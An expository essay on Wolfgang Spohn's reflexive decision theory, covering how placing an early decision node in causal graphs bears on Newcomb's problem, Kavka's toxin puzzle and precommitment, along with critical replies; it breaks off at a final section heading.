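# Early decisions in causal models: reflexive decision theory as an account of precommitment and planning ahead

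## What are the problems, and what does a causal model of a choice contain?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and what she wants. Most of it treats a choice as a single event: the agent looks at her options, picks one, and the consequences follow. But people also decide things in advance, and sometimes the advance decision has effects of its own, because somebody notices it and reacts. A reflexive causal model represents this. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which the agent's decision appears as a cause in its own right, separate from the act it leads to. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, uses such models to defend answers to two well-known puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle. His own school, causal decision theory, had usually rejected those answers. (Causal decision theory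 is the view that an agent should judge an act by what she can expect it to cause.)

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it guessed that she would two-box. The agent knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor is very accurate. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets its success rate at 99%.

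| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* because it pays more whatever the predictor did. But nearly all one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and nearly all two-boxers with $1,000.

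Dominance reasoning is not always safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as settled independently of what he does. Whether the agent in front of the boxes is making the same mistake depends on which kind of independence matters, and a causal graph is a convenient way to distinguish the kinds precisely.

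### Variables, arrows and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. A variable stands for anything that could turn out in more than one way, such as whether the agent takes one box or two. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop, so nothing in the graph causes itself. The graph comes with the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of its direct causes.

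Spohn's ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem has three variables. B is the act (taking one box or two), P is the prediction, and M is the money the agent receives. Arrows run from B to M and from P to M because the payout depends on both. No arrow runs from B to P, because the act cannot change a prediction that has already been made. No arrow runs from P to B either, because the prediction does not affect the agent. Spohn points out that the problem requires only that the act have no causal influence on the prediction, and that putting the prediction first just makes this easier to see.

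Still, B and P match 99% of the time, and something has to account for that. When two things go together and neither causes the other, the usual explanation is a common cause, a third variable with arrows to both. In Newcomb's problem the obvious candidate is some fact about the agent herself. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, takes it to be her disposition. Call it X. The fuller graph then has four arrows:

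- X → B
- X → P
- B → M
- P → M

Common causes make *conditioning* on a variable different from *intervening* on it. In the standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. A doctor who sees a stranger light a cigarette gains some evidence that he carries the gene, and so that he will develop cancer. She has conditioned on his smoking, which means she has learned that he smokes and updated her beliefs about everything connected with it, including its causes. If she instead makes him smoke, regardless of what he wants, she has intervened, and his smoking is no longer evidence about his genes. In the graph, intervening means setting the value of one variable from outside, deleting the arrows that lead into it, and letting the change spread only along the arrows that lead out. Variables that are not downstream keep the probabilities they had.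 The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as *do*, so *do*(B = one box) means setting the act to one-boxing without changing the disposition or the prediction.

### Why the two theories disagree

Under both main theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For simplicity, we count each dollar as one unit of utility, however many the agent already has. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

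According to evidential decision theory, she should judge an act by the outcomes she would expect on learning that she does it. So she conditions on B, and the news travels backwards along the arrow to X and from there to P. If she learns that she takes one box, she should be 99% confident that the million is there; if she learns that she takes both, 1%. That gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
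- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The evidential decision theorist takes one box, and she would do so even with a far worse predictor. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A causal decision theorist treats the act as an intervention instead. She deletes the arrow from X to B, and the prediction then keeps whatever probability it had before she considered her options. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she has the one-boxing disposition, and that the predictor reads dispositions correctly 99% of the time. The chance that the million is in the box is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.8%, and it is 10.8% whichever act she supposes herself to perform. One-boxing is worth $108,000 and two-boxing is worth $109,000. Nothing hangs on the 10%. For any probability *p* that the box is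 full, the values are:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

So the causal decision theorist takes both, and the extra $1,000 is the same $1,000 that appeared in each column of the table.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that happens to reward irrationality. Two-boxers object that one-boxers choose an act because it is a sign of a good outcome, even though the act does nothing to cause that outcome.

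The evidential verdict depends on the agent's limited knowledge of herself. If she already knew the value of X, her act would give her no further evidence about the prediction, and X would be said to "screen off" the act from the prediction. Ellery Eells used this to argue that a rational agent who knows her own beliefs and desires will take both boxes even on the evidential theory. His critics reply that not every agent has that kind of self-knowledge. The two theories disagree in the usual version of the problem, where the agent is unsure enough about X for her act to be evidence about the prediction.

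The causal verdict also assumes that choosing an act *is* an intervention on it. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the quarrel comes down to this. In a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, they write that the two camps share their normative principles but disagree about the causal process: causal decision theorists think an intervention occurs when someone decides, and evidential decision theorists think otherwise. Schwarz warns against settling the matter by a play on words. "Intervene" has a technical sense in causal modelling, and it isn't obvious that real choices always fit it, even if it is natural to think that someone with a genuine choice is free to "intervene". After all, acts have causes. A person takes the opaque box because she decided to, and she decided to because of what she believed and wanted. A model that treats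 her act as uncaused leaves these causes out. The omission is often harmless, but Spohn suggests that in certain cases it isn't, because the decision has effects besides the act.

### The toxin puzzle

The omission is easier to notice in a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, introduced. In Spohn's version, a scientist approaches the agent in the evening and offers her $10,000. To get it, she must form the intention, by midnight, to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make her feel awful for a few hours and then wear off completely. The scientist has a "cerebroscope", a device that can tell from a person's brain whether the intention is there, and she pays on its reading alone. What the agent does at noon makes no difference to the money. (Kavka's own sum was $1,000,000, and his toxin caused a full day of illness. The puzzle works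 with either amount, provided the agent would gladly be sick for the money.)

The best result for her is to be paid and not drink. Being paid and drinking is nearly as good, followed by no money and no toxin, and drinking for nothing is worst. She cannot get the best result by planning to intend to drink tonight and then change her mind after midnight, because somebody who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend to. To be paid, she must actually intend to drink. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument that follows. Nothing she does at noon will affect whether she has the money, so at noon she will have no good reason to drink, and the sickness will give her a good reason not to. She can see all this tonight. Nobody can intend to do what she rightly believes she will have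 no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. Therefore she cannot form the intention or win the money.

Levy presents this as Kavka's argument rather than as settled, and philosophers have attacked several of its steps. Kavka drew two conclusions from the story. The first is that intentions are better understood as dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, than as commands people give themselves. If they were commands, the agent could watch the clock and issue one at midnight, but Kavka thinks that intentions, like beliefs, aren't fully under voluntary control. The second is that reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it, since the agent has strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

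Spohn's ordinary graph for this story has two unconnected parts. In one, drinking affects how she feels in the afternoon, and in the other, the cerebroscope reading affects the reward. If she treats drinking as an intervention, not drinking is better whatever the cerebroscope showed, just as taking both boxes was better whatever the predictor guessed. But the graph omits her intention, which is central to the story. An intention formed before midnight could influence both the reading and whether she drinks. Spohn adds a variable of this kind, which he calls a decision node, and most of what is distinctive in his theory follows from where in time he places it.

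### Three meanings of "precommitment"

In both stories the agent would do well to settle her later act before the predictor guesses or the device takes its reading. People call this precommitment, but they use the word for at least three different things.

The most familiar is a *binding device*, something outside the agent's will that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Homer's Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives a more ordinary example, a retirement scheme with a large penalty for early withdrawal. In Kavka's tale, the agent's son proposes several such devices. She could sign a contract giving all her assets to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she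 doesn't drink. Because either would work, the terms of the offer forbid such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

Causal decision theorists do not object to binding devices. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering one of them a contract that forces her to one-box and takes effect before the predictor makes the prediction. She would sign at once, because the contract is a cause of the prediction. If the predictor is just as accurate about people under contract, signing is worth $990,000 to her and not signing is worth $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to sign. If someone offers her the same contract after the prediction, she should refuse it even if it is free.

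A second use of "precommitment" is for an *early intention*, where the agent only makes up her mind beforehand. At noon she can still drink or leave the glass, and her decision adds no penalty for leaving it. This is what the scientist asks for. Some philosophers hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later even when it changes no payoffs, and on some versions of this view the agent should drink.

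The word can also refer to a *disposition*, a standing state that fixes how someone would act. An agent might cultivate one on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to become the sort of person who takes one box while still maintaining that one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. But a person can also have a disposition that she never chose, from habit or upbringing, and a predictor could still read it. Kavka may be right that intentions are a kind of disposition, but an early intention of the sort the scientist wants differs from these unchosen dispositions because the agent forms it by deciding, at a particular time and for reasons.

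A binding device does two things for her. It exists early enough for the predictor or the cerebroscope to respond to it, and it deals with the moment of temptation, either by removing the tempting option or by making it not worth taking. Early intentions and dispositions can clearly do the first, since they are what either detector would look for. The difficulty is with the second. At noon she has already won or lost the money, the glass is on the table, and nothing external prevents her from walking away. Can an intention she formed the night before, or a disposition she has always had, take the place of the ropes and make it rational for her to drink?

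## How does placing the decision before the prediction make one-boxing the best choice?

Spohn's answer is that an early intention can make it rational to drink the toxin, and that an early decision can make it rational to take one box. His argument depends on separating an act from the decision that causes it. Spohn uses three kinds of variable:

- An *action node* is something the agent does, such as drinking the toxin or taking both boxes.
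- An *occurrence node* is anything else that happens, such as the cerebroscope reading or the prediction.
- A *decision node* is the state of mind that causes the act. It includes the agent's beliefs and desires, and the intention they lead her to.

Much of the literature uses "decision node" for the act itself, which Spohn thinks blurs the distinction between decision and act from the start. The toxin puzzle is an easier place to begin than Newcomb's problem because the cerebroscope responds to the decision whether or not the act follows.

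### Deciding about the toxin at noon or before midnight

Suppose the agent makes up her mind only at noon, with the glass in front of her. Spohn's graph of this late decision has two separate chains:

- decision → drinking → how she feels
- cerebroscope reading → reward

Her decision has no connection to the device's reading, because she had not yet decided anything when the device took it. Whatever the reading showed, deciding to drink will only make her sick for an afternoon.

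But the scientist asked her to make up her mind before midnight. If she does, her decision comes before the reading and the act, and it influences both:

- decision → drinking → how she feels
- decision → cerebroscope reading → reward

Every arrow here represents an ordinary cause that runs forward in time. The decision to drink affects the reward, although drinking itself still does not.

To put numbers on this, suppose that being ill is as bad for her as losing $1,000. Suppose also that the cerebroscope reads intentions correctly 99% of the time, and that she does whatever she decides to do. With an early decision, her options are worth:

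- Deciding to drink: 0.99 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $8,900
- Deciding not to drink: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100

With a late decision, the reward has some fixed chance *q*, and her options are worth:

- Deciding to drink: *q* × $10,000 − $1,000
- Deciding not to drink: *q* × $10,000

At noon, deciding not to drink is always better by $1,000, because the illness is as bad as losing that amount. Before midnight, deciding to drink is better by $8,800, and it would still be better if the illness were as bad as losing $9,000. Both calculations use the same preferences and the same rule of choosing the highest expected utility, and they differ only in what her decision can affect.

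Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, rejects a graph with two decisions, one before midnight and another at noon. He accepts that people reconsider, sometimes for good reasons. But his graph represents the situation as the agent sees it while she is deciding, and if she expects to decide at noon, she hasn't already decided the night before.

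Spohn therefore sets a high standard for having decided. The agent must intend to keep to her decision until noon without reopening it. If she leaves open the slightest possibility of reconsidering, or even hopes that her body will refuse the toxin, she lacks the intention, and the scientist is right not to pay her. But she can have the intention and still fail to drink. She might gag when she tries to swallow, and Spohn thinks she would have earned the money anyway. The graph relies on the assumption that an agent can commit herself this firmly. Whether she would have any reason at noon to stay committed is a separate question.

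### The same change in Newcomb's problem

If the agent in Newcomb's problem decides while standing in front of the boxes, her decision comes after the prediction and can affect only her act:

- decision → act → money
- prediction → money

This is the usual causal argument for taking both boxes, with the decision added to the graph. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the chance that the opaque box is full.

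Spohn's alternative places the decision before the prediction:

- decision → act → money
- decision → prediction → money

The decision is now the common cause of the act and the prediction, which explains why they match. If the predictor reads decisions correctly 99% of the time, and the agent does what she decides, then deciding to take one box is worth $990,000 and deciding to take both is worth $11,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same figures for the two acts, but by different reasoning. Here the agent compares the effects of two decisions, including their effects on the prediction, rather than treating one-boxing as good news about a box that someone has already filled.

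Taking the second box is still worth $1,000 in the early graph. Suppose the agent has decided to take one box and the predictor has responded. If something outside her then made her take both, without changing her earlier decision, her expected payoff would be 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $991,000. So the best decision is to take one box, even though the best act, with that decision held fixed, is to take both. Spohn acknowledges that the best decision and the best act can differ, and holds that when they do, a rational agent maximizes the expected utility of her decision rather than her act.

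A two-boxer will probably reject that claim. She can say that the agent in front of the boxes still has an act to choose, whatever the agent decided earlier. Spohn replies that, from the agent's own point of view, nothing is left to choose, because the agent made the decision earlier and is now carrying it out.

It is less clear when the agent could have made this decision. The scientist asks for an early decision, but people usually imagine hearing about Newcomb's boxes after the predictor has made the prediction. Spohn suggests that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that the predictor may have observed her consistent rationality.

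His 2003 paper does not insist that the early graph must be right. Perhaps the predictor works in some other way, or has simply been lucky. Spohn says only that the agent should decide on one box if she is sure enough that the predictor has a correct picture of her. With these payoffs, she doesn't have to be very sure. Let *c* be the probability she gives to the early graph, and suppose that otherwise the chance of the million is fixed. Deciding on one box is then better by:

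*c* × $979,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000

This is positive whenever *c* is above about 0.1%. So if the agent accepts Spohn's standard of judging the decision by its effects, even a small chance that her decision influenced the prediction is enough to favor one-boxing. A convinced two-boxer therefore has to argue that the early graph is practically impossible in this story, not just unlikely, or that the agent should judge her act instead of her decision.

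### Eells's graph, where something else causes the decision

Spohn takes the idea of including the decision from Eells's defence of two-boxing. In Eells's graph, some further variable X causes both the decision and the prediction:

- X → decision → act → money
- X → prediction → money

X might be something about the agent's psychology or upbringing, but it matters here only for how it influences her act. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) quotes a passage in which Eells assumes that X works by giving a rational person certain beliefs and desires. She then uses these to evaluate her options and picks the one that comes out best.

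If this is right, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has all the information about X that her act could give her. Decision theorists call this the "metatickle" argument. A "tickle" is a reliable sign of the state of the world. Huttegger's example is a sensation in the left little finger that the agent feels only when the million is in the box. Once she has felt it, she learns nothing new about the box from her choice. A metatickle is a fact about her own beliefs and desires that serves as the same kind of sign.

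Suppose an evidential decision theorist examines her state of mind and concludes that there is a 1% chance that the box is full. *Can you control the past?* gives the expected values in that case as $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If she finds instead that she is in the state of mind of a typical one-boxer, the chance might be 99%, and the values would be $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in either case. Without this self-knowledge, she treats each act as evidence of a different state of mind, so she compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. Once she knows her state of mind, she has to compare both acts given that state.

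Critics have found several gaps in this argument. Huttegger complains that Eells doesn't make clear whether the crucial beliefs and desires are the ones the agent starts with or ones that emerge as she deliberates. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of two prisoners who each choose whether to inform on the other. Each may slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. A slip doesn't come from a prisoner's beliefs and desires, so knowing them won't remove the correlation. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later dropped the original assumption that the common cause fully accounts for the correlation between its effects, and defended evidential decision theory based on the nature of rational deliberation instead.

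Eells and Spohn reach opposite answers mainly because their graphs differ in what the agent's decision would change. In Eells's graph, if she had decided differently while X stayed the same, the prediction would also have stayed the same, so she gains nothing by deciding on one box. In Spohn's early graph, a different decision would probably have produced a different prediction. Self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because in both graphs someone who already knows what the agent decided learns nothing more about the prediction by seeing what she does.

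### What counts as a reflexive decision graph

Spohn defines a *reflexive decision graph* as a causal graph with action, occurrence and decision nodes that meets two conditions:

- Each action node has exactly one direct cause, and it is a decision node.
- Each decision node directly causes at least one action node.

Spohn considers an objection to allowing only one decision for each act. A woman sincerely promises to marry her fiancé, and two weeks later she just as sincerely decides not to. An outside observer should say that she made two real decisions about the same act. Spohn agrees, but his restriction applies to the agent's own perspective. If she had expected, when she made the promise, that she would decide again later, she would not have decided the first time.

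He also considers and rejects three stricter definitions. One would require a separate decision for each act, but people sometimes decide on a whole course of action at once. Another would require each decision to come immediately before its act, but people plan at night what they will do the next morning, and they choose their holidays months ahead.

The last would allow decisions to cause only acts. The cerebroscope is an obvious counterexample, although it is science fiction. Spohn adds that in everyday life people's faces and gestures reveal what they intend, and that we find someone eerie if only his acts reveal anything about his inner life. Spohn's argument for one-boxing and for drinking depends on such side effects, because if a decision could influence the world only through the act, the early decision could not affect the predictor or the cerebroscope.

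The requirement that only a decision can cause an act also limits the theory. If an agent's tendency to slip were correlated with the prediction, as it is for van Fraassen's prisoners, the graph would need an arrow from that tendency to the act, which the definition doesn't allow. Spohn's graphs can represent an agent who sometimes fails to do what she decided only if her failures are not correlated with the prediction except through her decision.

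### How the decision disappears from the model again

Ordinary decision models have no decision nodes, so Spohn has to explain how his graphs relate to them. He wants to keep a principle he calls "no probabilities for acts", which he regards as central to causal decision theory. Under this principle, a model of a choice should not include probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. She may be able to predict that she will take one box, but only because she has already formed the intention to do so, so the prediction can't help her form it.

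From this he derives a further principle, that the acts in such a model have no causes. To represent something as a cause of an act, a model must include the probability of the act given that cause, and the first principle excludes such probabilities. This is why ordinary graphs have no arrows into the act. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for the first principle is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Huttegger is among those who don't accept the first principle, since he finds it natural to assume that people can assign probabilities to their future acts while they deliberate.

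Spohn sees the appeal of that view, because people predict their own behaviour all the time. For example, someone who brushes her teeth every night can be confident that she will do so tonight. People also adopt strategies that make their later acts depend on events, and can then work out how likely each act is. So he allows a reflexive model to contain probabilities for acts, including the one under consideration. But he holds that the probability of that act plays no part in choosing it, and he shows how to remove that probability.

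He begins with a condition about self-knowledge, which he takes from Eells. When the agent makes the first decision in the graph, she is certain which decision situation she is in, meaning that she knows her own beliefs and desires and the choice they support. This threatens to be circular. The reflexive model is supposed to describe her whole state of mind, but now it includes her knowledge of that same state of mind. Spohn's solution is that what she knows herself to be in is a smaller model. It contains everything relevant to her choice but leaves out the present decision node and her certainty about it. This smaller model is the *truncated reduction* of the larger one, and it takes four steps to build:

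1. Remove the node for the present decision.
2. Draw an arrow from anything that caused the decision to everything the decision directly caused.
3. Draw an arrow from each act the decision directly caused to everything else the decision directly caused, even if the other thing happened earlier.
4. Remove every arrow that leads into one of those acts.

Any later decisions stay in the model. In Newcomb's problem there are none, so the result is an ordinary decision graph.

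In Eells's graph, the second step adds an arrow from X to the act, and the fourth step removes it. X still causes the prediction, but the act and the prediction are now independent, so the agent should take both boxes. In the late graph without X, the decision causes only the act. Removing the decision node leaves the familiar graph in which the act and the prediction separately affect the money.

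In the early graph, the decision causes both the act and the prediction. The third step therefore draws an arrow from the act to the prediction, and nothing removes it:

- act → prediction
- act → money
- prediction → money

In this smaller graph, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Applying the same steps to the toxin puzzle produces an arrow from drinking to the cerebroscope reading, and drinking has a higher value than not drinking.

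When a graph leaves out some variables, an arrow between two of the remaining ones can mean that they share an omitted cause, not only that one causes the other. So these arrows don't have to mean backward causation, which Spohn agrees would be absurd, even though the cerebroscope takes its reading about twelve hours before the agent drinks. Similarly, someone who leaves air pressure out of her graph might draw an arrow from a falling barometer to the storm that tends to follow, although the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Spohn calls the arrow from the act to the prediction a "shadow arrow" because it is what remains when the decision is left out of the graph.

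The third step draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction happens first. This direction matters because the fourth step would remove an arrow from the prediction to the act, and then two-boxing would win. Spohn points out that if the device took its reading *after* the agent drank, the arrow would run forward in time and survive. He thinks the timing should make no difference, since the decision causes the reading in either case. This argument shows that early and late readings should be treated alike, but it doesn't show which treatment is right. A two-boxer could just as consistently remove the arrow in both cases, on the grounds that drinking causes neither reading. Spohn keeps both arrows because he wants the smaller model to preserve the information that the act and the reading have a common cause. So the third step depends on his view that the effects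 of the decision are what matter, and it can't independently support that view.

Spohn also mentions a technical difficulty in a footnote to the 2003 paper. If the agent is certain that she has decided on one box and that she will do what she has decided, she gives two-boxing a probability of zero. The standard formula for conditional probability would then require dividing by zero, so the probability of the prediction given two-boxing is undefined. Spohn thinks this can be repaired, for instance by giving two-boxing a tiny positive probability and letting it shrink towards zero.

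The reduction leaves one choice in each puzzle, so the usual rule of maximizing expected utility is enough. Spohn wrote in 2012 that he did not know the right general rule for graphs with several decisions and believed that nobody did. *Reflective choice* (Spohn, 2025) proposes a new rule for decision situations that change.

*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing from a causal model, but it adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal graph instead of using shadow arrows. Viger, Hoefer and Viger argue that a rational person's mental states must fit together over time, much as a good golf swing includes the follow-through after the ball has gone. They think this coherence connects the choice and the prediction through a common cause, and that the usual argument for two-boxing overlooks it.

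### Is this still causal decision theory?

Like evidential decision theorists, Spohn recommends one-boxing for the $990,000, and in his reduced graph the act is evidence about the prediction. But he denies that he has become an evidential decision theorist, and he explains the difference with three stories about smoking. In all three, smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but the causes of the correlation differ.

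| What causes the cancer | Can a decision about smoking affect the risk? | Spohn's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes, through the act | Don't smoke |
| A gene that also causes the desire to smoke | No | Smoke, if you want to |
| The desire to smoke, by some route other than smoking | Yes, but not through the act | Don't smoke, and don't want to |

The first row shows how smoking really works, and both theories tell the agent not to smoke. The second row separates Spohn from a simple evidential decision theorist, who would abstain because smoking is a sign of the gene. Spohn says abstaining would be pointless. The gene causes the desire, just as X causes the decision in Eells's graph, and the agent can't change her genes by making up her mind early. So he allows evidence to count only when the act and the other event are linked because the agent's own decision causes both.

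The third row is Spohn's parallel to one-boxing and drinking the toxin. It is also the least convincing of the three, because a desire is not a decision. If the craving itself causes cancer, a woman who craves a cigarette and turns it down is in as much danger as one who smokes it. Spohn answers that a rational person who understood the danger would not have the desire. That requires more control over one's desires than most people seem to have. The toxin puzzle doesn't require it, because the cerebroscope detects an intention to drink, and the agent can intend to drink while dreading the sickness.

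Spohn gives two further reasons for keeping the name "causal decision theory". All the arrows in his reflexive graphs stand for ordinary causes. Two-boxing also can't be what defines causal decision theory, because Eells recommended it too, and people classify his theory as evidential.

In the online discussion *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, one reader worried that Spohn might have changed causal decision theory and kept its name, though the same reader found the classification reasonable after eight pages. The worry has some basis, because if causal decision theory judges an *act* by its expected effects, it still favours taking both boxes in the early graph, by $991,000 to $990,000. Spohn arrives at one-boxing by applying causal reasoning to the decision instead of the act.

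Glymour and Meek's point about intervention gives another way to describe the disagreement. As Stern explains, their only rule is to maximize conditional expected utility. If the agent thinks of herself as intervening on her act, she should take both boxes. If she thinks of herself as intervening on an early decision, which then influences both the prediction and the act, she should decide to take only one.

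## Can someone have decided before ever hearing of the problem?

Spohn's case for one-boxing requires the agent to decide before the prediction is made. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for such an early decision, but the agent in Newcomb's problem usually hears about the boxes only after the prediction. If she first thinks about them then, it seems that she can decide only then, which is too late.

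Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. He accepts that she may start deliberating only when she hears about the boxes, but denies that she must decide only then. She may have been committed to taking one box all along, and may discover this by deliberating. He adds that the predictor could distinguish a real commitment from an apparent one, just as the cerebroscope can.

Spohn supports this with a comparison to belief. Most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa, and they believed it before they ever considered the question. In his view, people who reflect on what to do often find, similarly, that they had already made up their minds. He admits that it sounds strange to call someone decided on a matter she has never thought about. He says this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part and that his account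 of the toxin puzzle doesn't share it.

### Is the commitment like an unconsidered belief?

The polar bears are a good example because anyone who knows that they live on Arctic ice can answer the question immediately. Someone who can multiply, by contrast, has to work out that 17 × 23 is 391, and it would be odd to say that she believed this before she did the calculation. She had the ability to reach that belief once somebody asked.

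Newcomb's problem looks more like the sum. Spohn was an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976 until a few years before he wrote the paper. A predictor who studied him in 1990 and offered him the boxes a week later would presumably have expected him to take both. Spohn can reply that he was reasoning badly then, and that only a fully rational agent is committed to one box all along. But then few people qualify, and an agent facing the boxes can't assume she is one of them.

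It is also doubtful that rationality would commit anyone to one-boxing in advance. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reads Spohn as recommending that people bind themselves to one-boxing even if they have no idea they will ever face the problem. He then describes a variant, "Newcomb's Revenge", in which the boxes look the same, but a demon has worked out what the agent would do in the *original* problem and put the million in the opaque box only if the agent would have taken both boxes there. Everybody should take both boxes in the Revenge. Those who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

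Suppose that the predictor and the demon never make mistakes. Someone disposed to one-box in the original problem then gains $999,000 from that disposition if she meets the predictor and loses $1,000,000 if she meets the demon. Schwarz points out that nobody can say which meeting is more likely without more information about the world. One of his readers objected that people reward trustworthy people all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that the everyday cases may not have Newcomb's structure, because real people care about integrity and each other as well as money. Even if the reader is right, experience only supports being trustworthy in general, which is much less specific than a decision about Newcomb's two boxes.

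### What separates a decision from a disposition?

By Spohn's own standard, someone who has decided intends to keep to her decision and refuses to reopen it. A person who has never heard of the boxes has made no decision about them that she could keep to or refuse to reopen.

Spohn also requires the agent to know her decision situation when she decides. If she decided years ago, she needed to know it then, before she had heard of the boxes, the money or the predictor. Spohn could say that she committed conditionally to taking one box if she ever met such a predictor. She would then not need to have known about any actual boxes, but a conditional commitment she never considered is very hard to tell apart from a disposition.

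The difference changes the graph. If the predictor detected a disposition that led her to decide only after she heard about the boxes, that disposition is the common cause X in Eells's graph, and Spohn agrees that she should take both boxes in that case. So a disposition supports Spohn's case for taking one box only if having it already counts as having decided.

Spohn's later talk *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* gives some reason to doubt that having a disposition counts as having made a decision. He says that people can rationally influence what they will want later, but they can't simply decide to have a different will, as they would choose a meal from a menu. A disposition that someone merely finds in herself seems to be like a desire in this respect. If she had spent years training herself to be trustworthy, she would deserve some credit for the result, but her decision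 would have been to train.

Mullen's doctoral thesis (2018) sharpens the problem by proposing that an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. This should appeal to Spohn, who also wants agents to evaluate decisions. But an agent in front of the boxes can at best be certain that she can decide on one box now, not that she can have decided on it last year.

### If the matter is settled, what is deliberation for?

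If the agent was committed all along, her deliberation looks like an attempt to find out what she has already decided. That fits badly with Spohn's "no probabilities for acts" principle, under which a prediction of her own act can't help her choose it. In the talk, Spohn says that deliberation presupposes several options, each of which the agent can take.

Spohn's best reply, also in the talk, is to distinguish the perspective of an agent who is deliberating from that of someone observing her. The agent is asking what to do, and in her model the acts she is considering have no causes. An observer explaining her act can trace it to her beliefs and desires, and then to their causes. Spohn accepts that, from the observer's perspective, her act may even be fully determined.

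Spohn denies that the observer's perspective is the more basic one, even though its causal picture is more complete. People try to act as they think they should, and they partly succeed. So a psychologist who wants to explain their behaviour needs a view about what it would be rational for them to do, and philosophers still disagree about that. Spohn imagines a demon who knows the position of every particle and all the laws of physics. He argues that even this demon would have to ask practical questions itself before it could understand what people are doing when they discuss how they ought to act.

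In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is an observer who can truthfully say that the agent's choice was settled long ago. The agent can also truthfully say that both acts are open to her, and her deliberation matters because it is one of the causes of her act. This is a good answer to the worry that a predictable person has no reason to deliberate. But it also makes a commitment from long ago harder to include in her graph, because Spohn's reflexive graphs are supposed to show the agent's perspective rather than an observer's, and as far as she can tell in front of the boxes, she is making up her mind now.

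Some writers conclude that a truly committed agent has stopped making decisions. Schwarz thinks that someone who bound herself to one-boxing in advance decides nothing when she reaches the boxes and only carries out her plan. *Decision theory when you can't make decisions*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that someone who claims her nature already commits her to one box is saying that she has no other option. In its view, if she does have another option, she is choosing between some fixed sum and the same sum plus $1,000, and should take both boxes. The post also claims that a person's act isn't free if someone can predict it better than chance however hard she tries to prevent this.

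A commenter replied with the example of a calculator that prints 83 when someone enters 71 + 12. Other people may already know the answer, but the sum still determines it. In the same way, a person's own reasoning determines what she chooses, and she still has to do that reasoning even if a predictor has worked out the result beforehand. This seems right as far as freedom goes. A woman whose husband always knows what she will order still orders her own dinner. But *Decision theory when you can't make decisions* also asks how someone who isn't already a one-boxer can become one at the last moment, and the example doesn't answer that. It says that choosing what kind of reasoner to be amounts to committing in advance, which the problem doesn't allow.

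The same commenter suggested acting on the commitments one *should* have made, even if one had no chance to make them. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes advice of this general kind as something like "cooperating with your past self". Neither proposal requires Spohn's claim that the agent had in fact decided. But if someone hears of the problem late, her past self never asked her to do anything, and she would need a reason to keep a commitment she never made.

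### Burgess's advice depends on the time

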